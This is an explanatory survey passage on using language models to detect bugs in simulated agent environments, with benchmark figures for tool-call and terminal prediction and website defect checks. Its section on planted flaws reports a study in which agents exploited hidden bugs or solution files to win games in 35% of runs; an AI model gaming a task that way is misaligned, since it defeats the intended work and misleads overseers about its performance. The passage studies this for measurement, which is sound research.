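A language model can also judge whether two responses are equivalent. AgentWorldBench, from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), uses such a judge to score each predicted response for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. This allows for harmless rewording, but a response with one wrong number could score well on format and realism, so the average may hide a small bug.

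### How well language models predict tool calls

*EnvSimBench* contains 400 calls from 167 simulated environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service. For each call, a model must predict the response and the list of state changes. The correct answers come from running the real program. Liu, Hui and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted a state prediction as correct only if every field matched.

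When a call should change nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it should change something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised this to between 19% and 25%. A larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows where the errors arise:

| Changes in the correct answer | Correct states, worst model | Correct states, best model |
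|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

How hard a call is to predict depends on how its changes are related, as well as how many there are. In the original set, six models correctly predicted a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because all ten changes followed one pattern. Calls that changed several unrelated fields were much harder to predict.

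A detector that flagged every mismatch would be useless at this level of accuracy. Even with the best reasoning result, it would raise a false alarm on about 75% of correct steps that change the state. If a task has three such steps and the errors are independent, fewer than 2% of correct episodes would pass. Raising the step threshold to allow one wrong field would miss the stock bug, which affects only one field.

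Some errors come from unpredictable values, such as the exact time of a call. On calls with at least three changes, 23% to 28% of failures contained such values, depending on the model, so ignoring them would fix at most about a quarter of these failures.

The comparison can also miss a bug when the model makes the same mistake as the environment. Liu, Hui and colleagues found that models often left out the side effects of an action. Reducing the stock is a side effect of placing an order, so a model that left it out would predict what the faulty shop does. Combining several models may not help. For a call that returned borrowed equipment, four models predicted the same wrong status, a plausible value that didn't appear in the code.

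The high accuracy on calls that change nothing looks more promising, since it suggests that a model could catch a failed payment that still creates an order. However, many models also predicted no changes for calls that should have changed five or more fields. If the environment makes a change that the model did not predict, the model may therefore be wrong, unless the tester has other evidence that the call should have failed.

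The benchmark is also easier than bug detection in one respect, because each model received the complete state before the call and the tool's source code. A tester who has the correct source code can simply run it. If the code comes from the environment being tested, a perfect model would predict the bug too, so there would be no mismatch to flag. A tester without any code needs a model that can infer the rules from recordings or documentation.

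Training on this task helps with simple calls. A small model that Liu, Hui and colleagues trained on other environments was right on 80% of the original calls with one change, but only 2% of those with five changes. Stronger general models have appeared since these tests and may do better.

### How well they predict terminals

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, two models trained to simulate programs and terminals. Qwen-AgentWorld had learned from recordings of seven kinds of environment. The test used 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven categories chosen to be difficult. Imgrund and colleagues ran each script in a sandbox for up to 30 seconds and required the predicted output to match the real output exactly. They also checked the exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded.

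| What makes the script difficult | Wrong output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Wrong output, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Code that resembles a familiar program but behaves differently | 9% | 69% |
| Instructions to the model inside the script | 4% | 45% |
| Long or unpredictable running time | 52% | 69% |
| Random results or timing | 69% | 91% |
| Details of particular software versions | 59% | 91% |
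| Dependence on the network, devices or current time | 95% | 89% |
| Very long output | 75% | 84% |
| All scripts | 52% | 77% |

The highest failure rate, 95%, is for one model on one category. The scripts were meant to approximate the worst case, so the failure rate on everyday commands is probably lower. Code World Model had to use a prompt written for its competitor, which may have hurt its results.

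Some of these failures would occur even with a perfect copy of the terminal. A script that uses random numbers can print different results on two correct runs, and one that prints the current time will print something different on each run. The tester has to exclude such outputs or check a looser property, as with the time of the order.

Failure rates were much lower for exit codes, at 9% for Qwen-AgentWorld and 23% for Code World Model. However, 612 of the 700 scripts ended successfully, so always predicting success would have failed on only about 13%. On the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld got the exit code wrong 51% of the time and Code World Model 99%. A detector built on either model would often mistake a correctly reported failure for a bug.

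### References from recordings and other sources

Long and colleagues built Trace2Env for cases where only recordings of the original program remain. The system turns these recordings into a "worldbook" of action formats, observed transitions and inferred rules. For each new action, a language model generates a response and a list of changes to the state from the worldbook and the current state. A separate program checks the changes against the rules before saving them.

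Trace2Env treats anything missing from its saved state as unknown rather than absent. A bug detector could use this to withhold judgement on a file it has no record of, instead of flagging it. In seven environments, including an online shop, Trace2Env predicted responses better than a model that received the same kind of information in an ordinary prompt. In two text games, actions an agent chose in the simulation were also more likely to work in the real game. Long and colleagues measured how well Trace2Env imitates an environment but did not use it to find bugs.

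No work from 2026 appears to have used a learned model as the reference for finding bugs in websites, terminals or tool environments. The closest is *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026), which starts a real environment and a learned model from matching states, runs the same actions in both and compares the results. But it treats the environment as correct and uses mismatches to repair the learned model. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned world model to find situations where an agent fails, so it tests the agent rather than the environment.

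Tools for testing ordinary apps use other references. *GUIPilot* (2025) checks an app's screens, and the transitions between them, against the designers' mock-ups. *RippleGUItester* (2026) compares an app before and after a code change and uses a language model to identify unintended differences. It also needs a filtering step, partly because temporary rendering errors in screenshots can cause false reports.

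A language model can also rely on its general knowledge of how apps work. In an example from *GUITestScape* (2026), an agent searched a task list for "Exercise" and the list stayed the same, so the judge reported the search as broken. This works when the correct behaviour is obvious, but it is less reliable for the shop, because some real shops reduce stock when they ship an order rather than when the customer places it.

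### Checking rules without a reference

Another approach is to look for contradictions within the environment. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used it on websites that language models had generated for training agents. Before any repairs, only 48.6% of the tasks on these sites were possible to complete.

Their system first runs fixed checks, such as whether every link leads to a page and every displayed value has a matching database field. Language models then look for missing page elements, implausible content, contradictions between pages and impossible tasks. When one model finds a defect, the system has others recheck whatever the defect might affect. For example, if a page is missing, they recheck the tasks that need it.

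To measure the system's reliability, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues inspected 80 unrepaired websites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects. The table gives the system's precision and recall for each category:

| Category | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A link to a page that doesn't exist | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Structural | A page without a required search bar | 91.2% | 86.7% |
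| Semantic | A price shown as "TBD" | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Consistency | A product with different prices on two pages | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| Feasibility | A form that the agent can't submit | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| Marker | A button with a faulty rule for updating the database | 92.3% | 88.9% |

Overall precision was 91.5% and recall 87.2%, or about 1,120 defects found, 165 missed and 100 false reports. Fixed rules alone had a precision of 96.1% but found only 39.4% of the defects. A single language model found 66.7%, with a precision of 78.4%. These results come from synthetic websites that the same team labelled, so they may not hold for sites that people wrote.

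One of the websites had a bug much like the one in the mug shop. Its "Add to cart" button changed the page but left the cart in the database unchanged, so nobody could complete a purchase. The unchanged stock is harder to find because it doesn't prevent a purchase, and every page may display the same wrong number. A tester would need a specific rule:

stock after the order = stock before the order − quantity ordered

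With this rule, the tester can catch the bug from a single order, without a reference or a learned model. But someone has to think of the rule and confirm that the shop is supposed to work that way.

Tests based on a written description can supply some of these rules. *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses one language-model agent to write tests from an environment's description and another to play the environment. The paper reports that the playing agent finds problems, such as unreachable goals and inconsistent updates, that checks of the code alone can miss. But if the description never mentions stock, neither agent has a firm basis for calling the unchanged number a bug.

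### Planting flaws to measure recall

A manual audit can miss defects, and a recall figure based on it will then be too high. Planting defects avoids this problem because the tester knows how many there are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this idea to study reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task as intended.

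In one study, a wrapper around text-based games such as Wordle gives the agent a small simulated file system and hides a flaw in it, such as a file containing the solution or game code with an exploitable bug. The wrapper receives every action, so it can record exactly when the agent uses the flaw, without a person or language model having to judge. Across twelve models, agents exploited a planted code bug in 35% of runs on average. This figure doesn't measure how well the agents detect bugs, because they were trying to win rather than find bugs, and some may have noticed a flaw without using it.

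A tester could adapt the wrapper to measure a bug detector's recall. In the shop, it could cancel the stock update after certain orders and record each time this happens. The detector must not have access to that record. The tester can then separate two causes of missed bugs:

recall = (flaws triggered / flaws planted) × (flaws flagged / flaws triggered)

Suppose the tester plants one flaw in each of 40 copies of the shop. The test agent triggers 30 of them, and the detector flags 24 of those at the right step. Recall is 24/40, or 60%. The agent triggered 75% of the flaws and the detector flagged 80% of those, so the tester should work on exploration first. The 80% is uncertain because it is based on only 30 flaws, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. The tester also has to run the detector on unmodified copies to measure false alarms, because a detector that flagged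 every step would catch every triggered flaw.

The result applies only to the kinds of bug the tester planted. A detector might find every missing stock update and still overlook a discount that the shop applies twice. Reintroducing bugs that maintainers have fixed in real environments would give a more realistic test set than inventing bugs, but it would still leave out those that nobody has found.

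Defects also differ in how much harm they do. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues put individual defects back into repaired websites and trained agents on them. Defects that made tasks impossible, such as a missing submit button, reduced the agents' success most, even though faulty content was more common. A tester could weight each planted defect by how much it lowers agents' scores, so that a detector that finds many misspelled labels but misses a broken checkout gets little credit.
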